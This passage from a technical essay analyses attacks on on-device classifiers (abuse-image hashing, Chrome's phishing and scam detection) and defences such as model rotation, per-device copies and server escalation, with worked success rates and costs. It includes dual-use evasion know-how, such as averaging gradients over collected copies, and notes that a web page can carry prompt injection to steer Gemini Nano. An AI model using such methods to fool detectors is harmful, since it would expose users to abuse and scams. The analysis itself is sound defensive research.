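Tampering can also be hard to detect. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks on randomized smoothing by someone who can influence the random number generator, including one that changes a single bit in every 64. It concludes that existing standards for random number generators don't protect against such attacks. Attackers using their own phone usually don't need to be this subtle, but subtle tampering would matter to a server that asks a phone to prove it used good randomness, or to a user whose phone someone else has compromised.

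The averaging still has some value when the noise is completely predictable, provided the owner leaves the app alone. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attack. Under attack, it scored 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three gave 88%. Most of the protection came from the cleaning step rather than unpredictability, so a vendor could ship a few fixed patterns instead of drawing fresh noise. Stronger attacks may well lower all these scores.

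When the phone belongs to the victim of a forced match, the attacker cannot control its noise. This helps against an alteration that works only on some draws of the noise, but does little against one like those that Athalye and colleagues built, which worked ten times out of ten.

### What ten or a hundred passes cost

The table extends the earlier estimate of 10 milliseconds per pass to battery use, assuming the phone draws 2 watts and has a 15 watt-hour battery. Actual figures vary a lot between phones and networks, but the proportions stay the same.

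| Passes per picture | Time per picture | Time for 1,000 photos | Battery used for 1,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1 second | 17 minutes | 4% |
| 5,100 | 51 seconds | 14 hours | 190% |

Ten passes are practical for almost any photo feature, but a hundred are best left until the phone is charging. The last row gives the number of comparisons DualShield makes to reach and certify a decision. A phone would rarely need the certificate, and without it DualShield makes 100 comparisons.

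DualShield also needs noisy versions of each reference picture. A vendor would have to compute their hashes in advance, because it could hardly put known abuse images on users' phones. With 100 noisy 96-bit hashes for each of 100,000 listed pictures, the list would take up 120 megabytes, and with 5,100 hashes per picture, about 6 gigabytes.

An ensemble of separate models takes extra storage as well as time, though not much if the models are small. Ten copies of MobileNetV2 with 8-bit weights would fit in about 23 megabytes.

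The attacker also needs more computation, but only for the pictures they want to alter. Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps with up to 100 draws each, or up to 40,000 gradient computations per picture. A graphics card that did 1,000 of these a second would finish in 40 seconds. The vendor's users, meanwhile, must run the extra passes on every photo they take.

A vendor might try to skip most of the extra passes by running one first and voting only when its result is close to the threshold. An attacker with the weights would then alter the picture to push that first result far enough past the threshold that the vote never happens.

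## Laboratory tests of model rotation and per-device variation

A vendor can also change the model itself, so that a stolen copy no longer matches the one on a victim's phone. Model rotation replaces the deployed model at intervals, while per-device variation gives each phone a slightly different one. Researchers call both moving-target defences, a term from network security, where computers may keep changing their addresses to misdirect attackers. *MTDeep* (2017), an early proposal for neural networks, picks a network at random from a small set for each picture.

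Per-device variation does nothing to stop people from evading the detector on their own phones, because they have the exact model they need to fool. It can protect a victim when an attacker needs a forced match or a malicious file to work on the victim's phone. Rotation can hinder both kinds of attacker, but only until they copy the new version and rebuild their attack.

### How much rotation can achieve

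Suppose an attack takes 2 days to build and succeeds 90% of the time on the model version it was built for and 54% of the time on the next. If the vendor releases a new version every 30 days, the attacker spends the first 2 days of each period using the old attack and the other 28 using a new one. The average success rate is (2 × 54 + 28 × 90)/30, or about 88%. With a new version every 3 days, it falls to (2 × 54 + 1 × 90)/3, or 66%.

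In general, if an attack takes time *B* to build and each version lasts for a time *T* that is at least as long, the average is

$$\bar{s} = s - \frac{B}{T}\,(s - s')$$

where *s* is the success rate on the current version and *s*′ the rate on the next. Rotating every two days brings the average down to 54%. Rotating faster than that gains nothing more, unless attacks work less and less well on later versions. The floor therefore depends on how well attacks transfer between versions, and a faster schedule only brings the vendor closer to it.

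This calculation overstates the benefit of rotation. It assumes that attacks are spread evenly over time, but an attacker who can wait until the new attack is ready will succeed 90% of the time whenever a version lasts longer than two days. It also assumes that every rebuild takes as long as the first, but an attacker who already has the extraction tools and the attack program may only need to run them again. If that takes an hour, rotating every 3 days leaves the average success rate at 89.5%.

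Rotation does give the vendor a second chance to catch attacks in files it has already let through. In the example, 60% of the attacks that fool one version also fool the next (54/90), so rescanning stored files with the new version would catch the other 40%.

### Pools of models that expire

The transfer rate in this example is invented, but Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, measured one. Their system, designed for a server, replaces its pool of ten models after every 1,000 queries. It makes and uses each pool as follows:

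1. It copies a trained base model ten times and adds different random noise to each copy's weights.
2. It retrains each copy on its own version of the training pictures, for example rotated or shifted by different amounts, until the copy is accurate again.
3. It adversarially trains some of the copies: five for handwritten digits, and eight or nine for the small CIFAR-10 photographs.
4. For each new input, a detector judges whether the input looks unlike the training data. If it does, the most confident of the adversarially trained copies gives the answer. Otherwise the most confident of the remaining copies does.

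The researchers built attacks by querying the first pool, then tried the successful ones on four later pools. On average, about 13% of these attacks still worked for digits and 79% for CIFAR-10. The table shows what the rotation formula gives at these rates, again assuming 90% success on the current version and two days to build an attack.

| New version every | Example (54% on next version) | CIFAR-10 transfer (71%) | Digit transfer (12%) |
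|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 88% | 89% | 85% |
| 7 days | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| 3 days | 66% | 77% | 38% |
| 2 days | 54% | 71% | 12% |

Whether attacks transfer between models matters a lot when models rotate every few days, but hardly matters with monthly rotation, because the attacker then has an up-to-date attack most of the time. The CIFAR-10 column is probably the better guide to photographs. Retraining the copies on different versions of the pictures helped only a little. In a separate test with pools of four CIFAR-10 models, it lowered transfer between the models from 95% to 86% for one attack and from 84% to 78% for another.

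Amich and colleagues also report strong results against what they call white-box attacks. Under projected gradient descent, the system classified up to 52% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 14% for a single adversarially trained model. But the attacker had the weights of the base model, not those of the models in the pool. An earlier version without the detector in step 4 scored 10%, the same as the unprotected base model, so the improvement came from detecting unusual inputs rather than from rotating models. The researchers didn't test an attack designed to fool the detector as well.

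### Models that each device makes for itself

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, had driver-assistance systems in mind. Every car leaves the factory with the same model and a set of training pictures, and then makes its own variants:

1. When the car's computer is idle, it adds random noise to every weight of the factory model.
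2. It retrains the result until accuracy stops improving. The new model is called a fork.
3. It repeats this to get about 20 forks. The random numbers never leave the car, so no two cars have the same forks.
4. To read a road sign, it runs the forks and takes the majority answer. If they disagree, it can ask the driver.

The attacker has the factory model and the training pictures, and knows the whole procedure except the random numbers. In a preliminary test, attacks on one model fooled a single new model of the same architecture 7% of the time for digits and German road signs, and 17% of the time for CIFAR-10. With 20 forks voting, the system correctly classified up to 98% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and road signs.

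However, these attacks were easy to stop. They used a method that looks for the smallest change needed to fool the factory model, so the altered picture barely crosses that model's decision boundary. A slightly different model may well classify it correctly. When Song and colleagues allowed larger changes, the attacks succeeded more often on the new model.

The tests also used attacks built on the factory model, although an attacker has everything needed to make forks. An attacker could generate 20 or 100 of them and search for a single input change that fools nearly all of them. The victim's forks come from the same process, so that change would probably fool many of them too. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea when they averaged gradients over random transformations.

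### Scheduling models across devices

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *EI-MTD*, tried to make the models differ in the way that matters for transfer. They measured the similarity of two models by the angle between their gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂:

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert\,\lVert g_2 \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the same changes to a picture affect both models alike, and −1 if they have opposite effects. The toy detector from the first section has a cosine of 0.60 with its look-alike, and the look-alike was useful to the attacker. Detectors A and B from the coin-toss example have a cosine of −0.44, and no small change fooled both.

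The researchers adversarially trained a large network and then trained six small ones together to imitate it. Leaving out a scaling constant, the training loss was

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} J_i + \lambda \max_{a \neq b}\, \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

where *J*ᵢ measures how far small network *i* is from the large one's answers. The second term penalises the most similar pair of networks, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

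Each of six Raspberry Pis (cheap single-board computers) held one network. A device that receives a picture sends it to a scheduling server, which picks one of the six at random to classify it. The server sets the odds by solving a game in which the defender moves first, like the one in the section on mathematical results.

On ImageNet, the strongest of four attacks succeeded 58.91% of the time against this system, compared with 71.26% against MobileNetV2, one of its members, on its own. These figures are the share of attacked pictures that were misclassified, so they probably include some that would have been misclassified anyway. MobileNetV2 misclassified 31% of unaltered pictures.

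The attackers had no weights from the six networks, so they used substitutes. In Qian and colleagues' full table for projected gradient descent, attacks succeeded 69% to 81% of the time when the substitute came from the same architecture family as the target, and 43% to 61% when it came from a different one. If the networks were scheduled with the published odds, the best of the five substitutes would succeed about 59% of the time. For any network used alone, some substitute succeeds at least 69% of the time, so scheduling lowers the attacker's success rate by about ten percentage points. A vendor might get more protection from using different architectures on different phones, which wouldn't require sending the user's picture to a server.

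### An independent re-test on malware

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) re-tested four moving-target designs as malware detectors. The four were MTDeep; the first version of Morphence; StratDef, which chooses among deliberately dissimilar models; and DeepMTD, which works much like the forked models in cars. The attackers saw only the detector's verdicts and didn't know it was a moving target. They trained four different kinds of substitute model and submitted only altered samples that fooled at least three of them.

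Up to 96% of the samples that passed this check evaded detection in each of two Android collections, compared with up to 42% in a Windows collection, where the test allowed fewer kinds of change. An attack that queried the detector directly did better on the Windows collection, averaging 69% across the defences. The researchers altered lists of program features rather than working malware, so these rates may overstate what an attacker could do with real files.

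They also submitted each successful sample 100 times. Every repeat got past DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep. Only StratDef caught some repeats, but the samples still succeeded 53% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the collection. Most of the designs resisted attack no better than a single adversarially trained network. Switching between models that share the same weak points adds little protection, even when the attacker has none of their weights.

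### Different copies for different phones

Retraining a model for every download would be far too expensive for most vendors, so several researchers have looked for quick ways to alter a finished model. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) add a second component to each copy that scatters artificial bumps and holes across the model's output, in different places for each buyer. An attacker's search for an adversarial input stops at one of these, and the input it finds is useless on other copies.

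On road signs, only 0.5% of attacks found on one copy worked on another, compared with 6.5% when the researchers trained each copy separately. But the researchers assumed that special hardware hides the weights. An attacker who has the weights could probably find the added component, remove it and attack the shared classifier underneath.

Two methods published in October 2026 assume that the attacker does have one phone's weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, propose VeilNN, which makes three kinds of change to each copy:

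1. It adds groups of neurons whose outputs cancel, so the next layer receives the same numbers as before.
2. It makes random changes to the weights.
3. It splits, merges and inserts layers, so that the copies have different structures.

Adding cancelling neurons and rearranging layers are meant to stop an attacker from recovering the original model. Neither step changes what the network computes, so neither changes its gradients, and the protection against transfer has to come from the changes to the weights.

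*Mind Your Boundaries* describes the second method, BMO. It treats the weights into each neuron as a vector, adds noise to the direction and keeps the length. For example, the weights (3, 4) have length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding noise of (0.1, −0.1) to the direction gives (0.7, 0.7), and restoring the length to 5 gives about (3.54, 3.54). According to the paper, the length mostly determines ordinary predictions and the direction determines where the model is vulnerable. BMO makes this change once, before the vendor ships the copy, and needs no retraining.

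Both papers report a defence rate, the share of attacks built on one phone's model that fail on another's:

| Result | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| Average defence rate | 49.19% | 68.68% |
| Defence rate at moderate noise | 49.19% | 60.98% |
| What counts as a successful attack | Any wrong answer | One chosen wrong answer |
| Attacker has the original model | 80.03% of attacks succeed | At most 45.99% fail |

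BMO looks much better than VeilNN, but the two papers define a successful attack differently. BMO counts only attacks that produce a chosen wrong answer, while VeilNN counts any wrong answer. Producing a chosen wrong answer is much harder on a model the attacker hasn't seen, so BMO would probably look worse by VeilNN's standard. BMO's standard is more relevant to forced matches.

BMO's defence rate also depends on the image dataset. Against a stronger gradient attack, *Mind Your Boundaries* reports a rate of 90% for the phone network MobileNetV2 on digits but 53% on ImageNet. The lowest ImageNet result was 39%, for the small network MobileViT. VeilNN lowers accuracy by about three points on average at moderate noise, and BMO lowers it by about three points in the ImageNet tests.

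Across these studies, the share of working attacks that also fool another version runs from 0.5% to 95%. The studies used different defences and different attacks, and the attacks probably account for much of the range. In the car study, separately trained models stopped at least 83% of the attacks that made the smallest changes. In the VeilNN tests, retrained models stopped only 30% to 44%, and the 30% was for attacks that made the largest changes. A vendor therefore has to measure the transfer rate for the rotation formula on its own versions, using attacks built to transfer, rather than take it from a published paper.

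### Why adversarial training scores zero

Both October papers report a defence rate of exactly 0% for adversarial training at every attack strength. This is odd, because Li and colleagues' adversarially trained MobileNetV2 still classified 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a strong attack with full access to its weights.

The zero probably comes from how the papers count attacks. An attack that fools one phone also fools every other phone with an identical model. If a test keeps only the attacks that fool the attacker's own phone and then tries them on the others, identical phones will score 0% however robust their model is, because the test leaves out every attack that the model resisted.

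Neither paper says outright that it counts this way, but in *Mind Your Boundaries*, a simple one-step attack succeeds exactly 100% of the time when BMO adds no noise. One-step attacks rarely fool a model on every picture, so the count most likely excludes the failures.

To compare the two kinds of defence fairly, we multiply the share of attacks that work on the attacker's own phone by the share of those that also work on the victim's. Attacks on an ordinary network succeed almost every time, so with VeilNN the product is about 1 × 0.51, or 51%. For Li and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the attack spoiled about 44% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, and all of those attacks would carry over to an identical phone, so the product is 0.44 × 1, or 44%. The test pictures and attack budgets differ, so this doesn't prove that adversarial training is better, but it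 may well protect a victim about as well as VeilNN, even though it doesn't stop attacks from carrying over between phones.

A vendor could combine the two by adversarially training the original model and then altering each copy, though neither paper reports this combination. The combined gain may be smaller than the product of the two effects, because attacks built on robust networks tend to transfer unusually well.

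### Collecting several phones' models

An attacker who has the original model does far better against both methods than one who has a single altered copy. With VeilNN at moderate noise, attacks built on the original succeeded 80.03% of the time, compared with 45.51% for attacks built on one phone's copy. The original is useful to an attacker because it contains what all the copies have in common. Someone who collects several copies can estimate the original.

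The toy detector with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) shows how. Suppose the vendor adds noise to these weights and ships three different versions:

- Phone 1 has (−1, −1, 4, −4).
- Phone 2 has (3, 1, 3, −3).
- Phone 3 has (4, −3, 2, 1).

The vendor adjusts the thresholds so that each phone gives the bad picture a score of 0.4. A phone flags the picture if its score is above zero. The attacker may change every pixel by 0.06, and the table shows the scores after each attack.

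| Attack built on | Phone 1 | Phone 2 | Phone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone 1's weights | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Phone 2's weights | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| Phone 3's weights | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| The average of all three | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Each single-phone attack fools only the phone it came from, because part of it exploits that phone's noise. The three sets of weights average exactly to the original, and the attack built on that average fools every phone. Real noise never averages out exactly, but the error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so averaging 100 copies leaves about a tenth of the noise.

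BMO is open to this kind of averaging because all its copies have the same structure. *Mind Your Boundaries* acknowledges that an attacker could collect many phones' models to infer the original, and it represents this case with an attacker who already has the original. At the strongest noise setting, 89% of attacks built on one phone's copy failed on other phones, but at most 46% of attacks built on the original failed. The paper doesn't measure how many copies an attacker would need to do as well as one who has the original.

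VeilNN rearranges the layers partly to prevent such comparisons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that an attacker could otherwise reconstruct the original by statistically analysing models from several phones. They tested VeilNN against existing tools for extracting models and analysing code, and found that it resisted them. But an attacker can skip the reconstruction, run all the copies side by side and follow the average of their gradients, as researchers did to break voting ensembles. Rearranging the layers doesn't interfere with this attack, and neither October paper reports testing it.

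Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the only direct test of several copies and call it preliminary. Protection declined gradually as more dishonest buyers pooled their copies. Those buyers could see only their copies' answers, so the result provides little evidence about what they could do with the weights.

Collecting variants may be easy. If the vendor makes a new variant for each download, an attacker can get another by reinstalling the app. Tying each variant to a verified account or to the phone's hardware would make collecting them slower and more expensive.

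### The cost of many versions

How much a vendor has to spend depends partly on how many versions it needs. Suppose it ships *m* versions in equal numbers, and a fraction *r* of the attacks that work on one version also work on any other. An attack built on one stolen copy then fools, on average, this share of all phones:

$$\frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) r$$

If *r* is one half, two versions lower the share to 75%, ten to 55% and twenty to 52.5%. Giving each of ten million phones its own version lowers it only to 50%. Ten or twenty versions therefore give nearly all the benefit against someone with one copy. More versions help mainly against people who collect copies, because they could soon own all twenty.

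Training takes little time and energy if the versions are independent. Song and colleagues made 20 road-sign models in about 45 minutes on a small computer with a graphics processor. Training from the factory model took as little as a quarter of the passes needed to train from scratch. If the computer drew its full 30 watts throughout, the job used about 22 watt-hours, or roughly one and a half charges of the phone battery assumed in the previous section. A phone could do this overnight while plugged in, but it would need the training pictures, so the method can't be used for models trained on abuse images.

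Training the versions jointly to differ takes much more computation, because the developer has to compare every pair, and a thousand versions would have nearly half a million pairs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that earlier projects of this kind produced only two and six models.

The vendor has to make each phone's noisy copy on its own servers and keep the original there. If it shipped one model and let each phone add its own noise, which takes almost no computation, every attacker would get the original, the case in which VeilNN and BMO do worst. The vendor also has to deliver a different file to each phone, but app stores are set up to send everyone the same one.

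Frequent rotation also requires the vendor to produce versions as fast as it uses them. Amich and colleagues state that the stock of finished pools must last longer than it takes to make the next one. For a phone model, safety testing and gradual release would probably take much longer than training.

Each version also makes its own mistakes, so the vendor has to test every version or accept some bad ones. If one version in 1,000 is badly broken, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one broken version. But with ten million versions, about 10,000 users would have a broken one. When someone complains of a false flag, the vendor also has to reproduce that person's exact version to investigate.

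Running an ensemble on the phone also takes extra computation and produces false alarms. Song and colleagues reduced the computation by running the forks one at a time and stopping once enough agreed, which cut the average number run from 20 to between three and eight. When any disagreement among the 20 forks raised an alarm, the system flagged more than 20% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. At a setting that stopped nearly all the attacks on road signs, it would still flag one ordinary sign in 25 for the driver to check.

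Each new version of an image-hashing model needs a new reference list, because hashes from different models can't be compared. If hashing one picture takes 10 milliseconds, rehashing a list of 100,000 takes about 17 minutes, and doing so for twenty versions takes less than six hours. Rotation or a small set of versions therefore needs very little computing. Organising the work is harder, because child-safety organisations would have to run each new model on the abuse images. Phones would also have to rehash their stored photos if the vendor wanted to rescan them.

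Producing a separate hash for each of ten million phones would take a single machine about 300 years. It would also weaken a safeguard. Apple's 2021 plan let users check that their phones carried the published list by comparing its fingerprint, but no single fingerprint can cover every phone if each has its own list. A vendor could then more easily add an entry to one person's list without anyone noticing.

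## Deployed systems in which the local model only screens and escalates

Rotation and per-device variation are meant to make a stolen model less useful against other phones. A vendor can also assume that attackers will fool the local model, and limit the harm by restricting what its verdict can do. In several widely used systems, the local model only warns the user or escalates the case to a server, which makes the decision.

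### From a warning to a penalty

The table orders the powers a vendor might give a local verdict by how much harm a wrong flag can do.

| What a flag does | Harm if the flag is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the user | An extra tap | Apple's Communication Safety |
| Asks a server | Some private data leaves the device | Chrome's phishing classifier |
| Blocks something | A user or website loses a feature until someone restores it | Chrome code for withdrawing a site's notification permission |
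| Reports the user | A parent or the police may believe a false accusation | Parental alerts that Apple planned and dropped |
| Penalizes the user | Loss of an account or money | A loan app that bans anyone its face check rejects (hypothetical) |

The order can change with the product. Sending a private photo to a server may do more harm than blocking a pop-up.

Apple released Communication Safety in December 2021. A model on a child's iPhone checks pictures sent or received through Messages for nudity, blurs those it flags, warns the child and offers ways to get help. Apple receives neither the picture nor the model's result. Apple's August 2021 launch summary also included a plan to let parents receive an alert if a child under 13 viewed or sent a flagged picture, but Apple dropped the alerts before release. Someone who tricked the model into flagging an innocent picture could have used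 the alerts to convince a parent that a child had opened a nude one, whereas the released version would only blur the picture and warn the child.

Limiting what the model's verdict can trigger protects people from false flags but does nothing to stop evasion. If an adult alters a nude picture until the model passes it, the child sees it unblurred, and no server checks the picture.

Google has written code that would let a local model go further. In August 2026, Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, had a switch for a feature that withdraws a website's permission to send notifications after an on-device model has judged several of them suspicious. To avoid mistakes, the feature requires a minimum number of suspicious notifications within a given period and exempts sites that the user engages with often. Google can turn such switches on and off remotely, so the code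 doesn't show which users have the feature.

### Chrome's lists of dangerous and safe sites

Chrome checks the sites people visit using Safe Browsing, a Google service that covers more than 5 billion devices. Chromium's *Safe Browsing* describes the method Chrome long used, a local filter followed by a server check. The browser stored a list of prefixes, the first few characters of the cryptographic hashes of dangerous addresses. When someone opened a page, the browser hashed its address and looked for the prefix in the list. If it found a match, it requested every full hash beginning with that prefix from Google, and warned the user only if one of them matched the page's full hash.

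Prefixes save space but produce accidental matches. With 32-bit prefixes and three million listed addresses, about one unlisted address in 1,400 would match. These matches did little harm, because comparing the full hashes ruled them out.

Misses were the bigger problem, because the browser immediately treated any address without a match as safe. Google (2024) found that most dangerous sites existed for less than ten minutes, while browsers updated their lists every 30 to 60 minutes. If Google listed a site the moment it went up, and people visited it at a steady rate for ten minutes, browsers updating every 30 minutes would have the new list in time for only 17% of those visits. For browsers updating every 60 minutes, the figure would be 8%. An attacker could therefore evade the list without knowing what was on it, by repeatedly moving to new addresses.

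In 2024 Google moved Chrome's standard setting to real-time server checks. The browser now stores a list of sites known to be safe and asks the server about any other address, according to Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*. Previously, it let an address through unless it was on a local list of unsafe sites.

To keep Google from collecting everyone's browsing history, Chrome sends the hash prefixes to Google through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the user's IP address. Chrome encrypts the prefixes first so that Fastly can't read them. Google can't tell who sent the prefixes as long as the two companies don't combine their records.

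Asking a server also takes time. Google's *Optimizing Safe Browsing checks in Chrome* announced that, from Chrome 122, pages could load while the check was running, so a user may see a dangerous page before the warning appears. If requests keep failing, Chrome goes back to the local list of dangerous sites for a while and again misses sites that aren't on it.

Where possible, reversing the default is probably the best remedy for misses. It is possible for web addresses because they are public and people spend much of their time on the same popular sites, but not for family photos, because nobody could list all the harmless ones.

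### Who decides that a page is phishing

The server's list contains only sites that Google already knows about. To find new ones, Chrome also runs a phishing classifier on the user's device. (Phishing sites imitate trusted ones to steal passwords or card numbers.)

Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, studied this classifier for three years, across Chrome versions 79 to 108. They write that when a page's local score passes the threshold, Chrome shows a warning and reports the page to Google at the same time. If that were right, anyone who could raise a legitimate page's score above the threshold could get Chrome to block it without Google's agreement.

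The source code contradicts this. In Chrome 105, a version within the study's range, Chromium handled a newly opened page as follows:

1. The browser checked whether it should classify the page at all. It skipped pages for which it had a recent answer, for example.
2. The local models scored the page and compared the scores with their thresholds.
3. If the models didn't find the page suspicious, the browser stopped there and sent nothing.
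4. If they did, the browser sent a report to Safe Browsing.
5. The browser showed a warning only if the server replied that the page was phishing.

Later versions keep this arrangement. According to a description in Chromium, the browser queries Safe Browsing "for a final verdict", and if the request fails, the user gets no warning. Chrome can show a warning without a new request only by reusing a server response from the previous 30 minutes. Pourmohamad and colleagues' second account, in which the server evaluates the report before blocking the page, fits the code better than their first.

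The browser therefore uses the local score only to decide whether to send a request. A forced match on an innocent page makes the browser send one unnecessary request, along with whatever that request reveals about the user. It could also use up one of the three reports the browser is allowed per day by default. Once the browser reaches that limit, it stops classifying new pages until the oldest report is a day old.

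Google may be preparing a milder warning for less certain cases. Chrome Story's *Chromium Tests Flag to Warn Users on Suspicious Sites* (2026) describes a switch, added in May 2026 and off by default, that enables warnings about sites Safe Browsing classifies as suspicious. Here too, the classification happens on the server.

### What the phishing classifier caught

Pourmohamad and colleagues first tested the classifier on its own by opening known phishing sites from PhishTank, a public collection, and reading Chrome's logs. In May 2020, 34% of 300 sites never received a score. According to the text, the classifier recognised 14% of the rest, which would be about 9% of all 300. But a chart shows a miss rate of 96% for that month, and in another passage, the 14% seems to refer to the last model they tested, in April 2023. On either reading, the classifier missed at least 86% of the phishing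 pages it scored.

The researchers then tested whether local detection helped Google block new sites for everyone. They put harmless imitations of phishing pages on new domains, visited them with Chrome and watched Google's blocklist for seven days. In May 2020, local detection contributed almost nothing. Google blocked only one of the 175 sites that the researchers hadn't reported, compared with 310 of the 315 they had reported directly, as measured on desktop Chrome.

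By April 2023 Google had added a model that examines a page's appearance, and the results were better. The researchers did not report any of the sites in this table. "Cloaked" sites try to show automated visitors a harmless page. "Enhanced" is an optional setting that shares more data with Google.

| Chrome setting | Type of page | Blocked within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Login form, random address | 18 of 35 |
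| Standard | Login form, address imitating a brand | 16 of 35 |
| Enhanced | Login form, random address | 23 of 35 |
| Standard | Login form, cloaked | 1 of 35 |
| Enhanced | Login form, cloaked | 3 of 35 |
| Standard | No login form | 0 of 35 |
| Enhanced | No login form | 0 of 35 |

The study's headline figure of 51% for uncloaked sites comes from the first row, which covers only 35 sites, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 67%. Speed was a bigger weakness, since Google blocked none of the sites in the first half hour and only 10% of those with login forms in the first hour. The median time to a block was 110 minutes, and Google estimates that most real phishing sites are gone long before then.

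These results measure how well one person's browser helps protect other users. They don't show whether the local model missed the unblocked pages, or flagged them and the server cleared them.

Hardly any of the failures required a stolen model. For the 34% of sites that got no score, the two most common causes were software faults. The model hadn't loaded in 37% of these cases, and there were problems capturing or reloading the page in 22%. The PhishTank sites were real criminal pages, but nothing in the study suggests that anyone had tuned them against the classifier's weights. Some of the pages without a login form asked visitors to scan a QR code first, and a criminal could discover by trial and error that such pages escape detection. Cloaking targets the server's inspection of the page, not the local model.

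Exploiting one of the failures does take knowledge of Chrome's code, which is public, but not of the model's weights. Chrome stops extracting a page's features after half a second, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could exploit this limit. Failures at this stage accounted for 11% of the unscored sites, or about 4% of all 300, and many of those may have been accidental. A 2016 study had attacked the filter's model itself, but criminals evidently didn't need to.

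Google has changed much of the system since April 2023, so these rates may no longer hold.

### When the local model passes a bad page

When Chrome's classifier mistakes a phishing page for a safe one, Chrome sends no report, so the server can't correct the mistake. Apple's photo-matching plan had the same limitation. Other ways of sending cases to the server can reduce the number of uncorrected mistakes.

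Suppose the local model flags a bad page with probability *d*, some other event triggers a report with probability *t*, and the browser picks the page for a random check with probability *s*. If the three are independent and the server recognises a fraction *v* of the bad pages it receives, the chance of catching the page on one visit is

$$v\,\big[1 - (1-d)(1-t)(1-s)\big]$$

Suppose *v* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.5. If only the local model can escalate pages, the system catches 45% of bad pages, or none if a leak lets attackers evade the local model every time. With *t* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.01, it catches 59% before such a leak and 28% after it, and nearly all of that 28% comes from the other triggers.

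Chrome has several such triggers, mostly for people who choose Enhanced protection. In Chromium's 2026 code, the browser can report a page when it asks to send notifications, locks the keyboard, makes the phone vibrate or copies text to the clipboard, or when the user clicks on a field for a card number. In these cases, a setting lets Chrome skip the phishing classifier and send the report with a local score of zero, so knowing the classifier's weights doesn't help an attacker avoid the report.

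Attackers can read the list of triggers in the public code, but avoiding those triggers makes scams harder to run. A fake virus alert is less frightening if it can't lock the keyboard, and a page that steals card numbers needs a field to type them in. Google can limit the card trigger to sites that are new to the user, or to pages opened from a text message on Android. This reduces the number of reports about innocent pages but also leaves some scam pages unchecked. By August 2026, Chromium also had a switch for checking a page when someone clicks on a password field. Chrome already contacts Google when someone enters a saved password on a new site.

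Escalation can also start from the server. With Enhanced protection, Google receives the addresses of unfamiliar pages as people visit them. If an address looks suspicious, the server can tell the browser to send a full report regardless of the local classifier's result, even if the site is on the list of those normally exempt from classification. This helps against cloaking because the report describes the page as the victim's browser loaded it. Users can also report a page themselves, which overrides the exemption too.

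### Gemini Nano as a witness

Since Chrome 137, released in May 2025, Google has used an on-device language model, Gemini Nano, to help detect tech support scams. These pages falsely warn of a virus to persuade victims to pay for repairs or hand over control of their computers. According to *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025), when a page triggers an event such as a keyboard lock, Chrome gives the page's content to Gemini Nano, which extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose. Chrome sends these signals to Safe Browsing, which combines them with other information about the site and decides whether to show a warning.

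Chromium sends a report whatever Gemini Nano outputs, and if the model can't run or the page has too little text, the report includes the reason. An attacker who fools Gemini Nano therefore corrupts one part of the evidence, but the server still receives a report on the page and can check for other signs. By contrast, if the phishing classifier fails to produce a score, Chrome sends nothing.

Bawa and colleagues list two unsolved problems. One is prompt injection, in which a page contains text meant to steer the language model's answer, and the other is bypassing the check through timing. A copy of the model would help an attacker with prompt injection, since they could try different wordings offline. The announcement gives no detection rate, so it is unclear how well the system works in practice. The system directly protects only people who have chosen Enhanced protection, though others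 benefit once Google adds a site to its blocklist.

Google may not keep this model on every device. The August 2026 code includes an option for Chrome on Android to use a server model for scam detection. That would deny attackers a local copy, but Chrome would presumably have to send the text of suspicious pages to the server.

### Random checks

A browser can also send the server a random sample of the pages its model has passed. An attacker can't avoid this by studying the model. At a 1% sampling rate, 300 visits give about a 95% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.99^300). If each check has only an independent 50% chance of recognising the page as phishing, the chance of detection after 300 visits is 78%, and reaching 95% takes about 600 visits. Sampling is useful against a page that thousands of people visit, because the first detection can protect everyone who comes later.

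The last column of the table assumes someone who opens 100 pages a day.

| Sampling rate | Visits for a 95% chance of a check | Pages this person sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | One a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | One every 2.7 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | One every 27 years |

Chromium's 2026 code included random checks for Enhanced users at a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, but a comment beside that number gives the rate as 1 in 100,000. According to the comment, other Safe Browsing features sample at 1 in 100, but browsers encounter exempt sites a thousand times more often than the local model causes them to report a page.

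Either rate is far too low to catch a particular short-lived page. At one in a million, a page with 300 visits has a 0.03% chance of being checked. The samples can still help Google estimate how much phishing its filter misses overall. By August 2026 the switch for these checks had disappeared from Chromium's list, which could mean that Google had dropped them or made them permanent.

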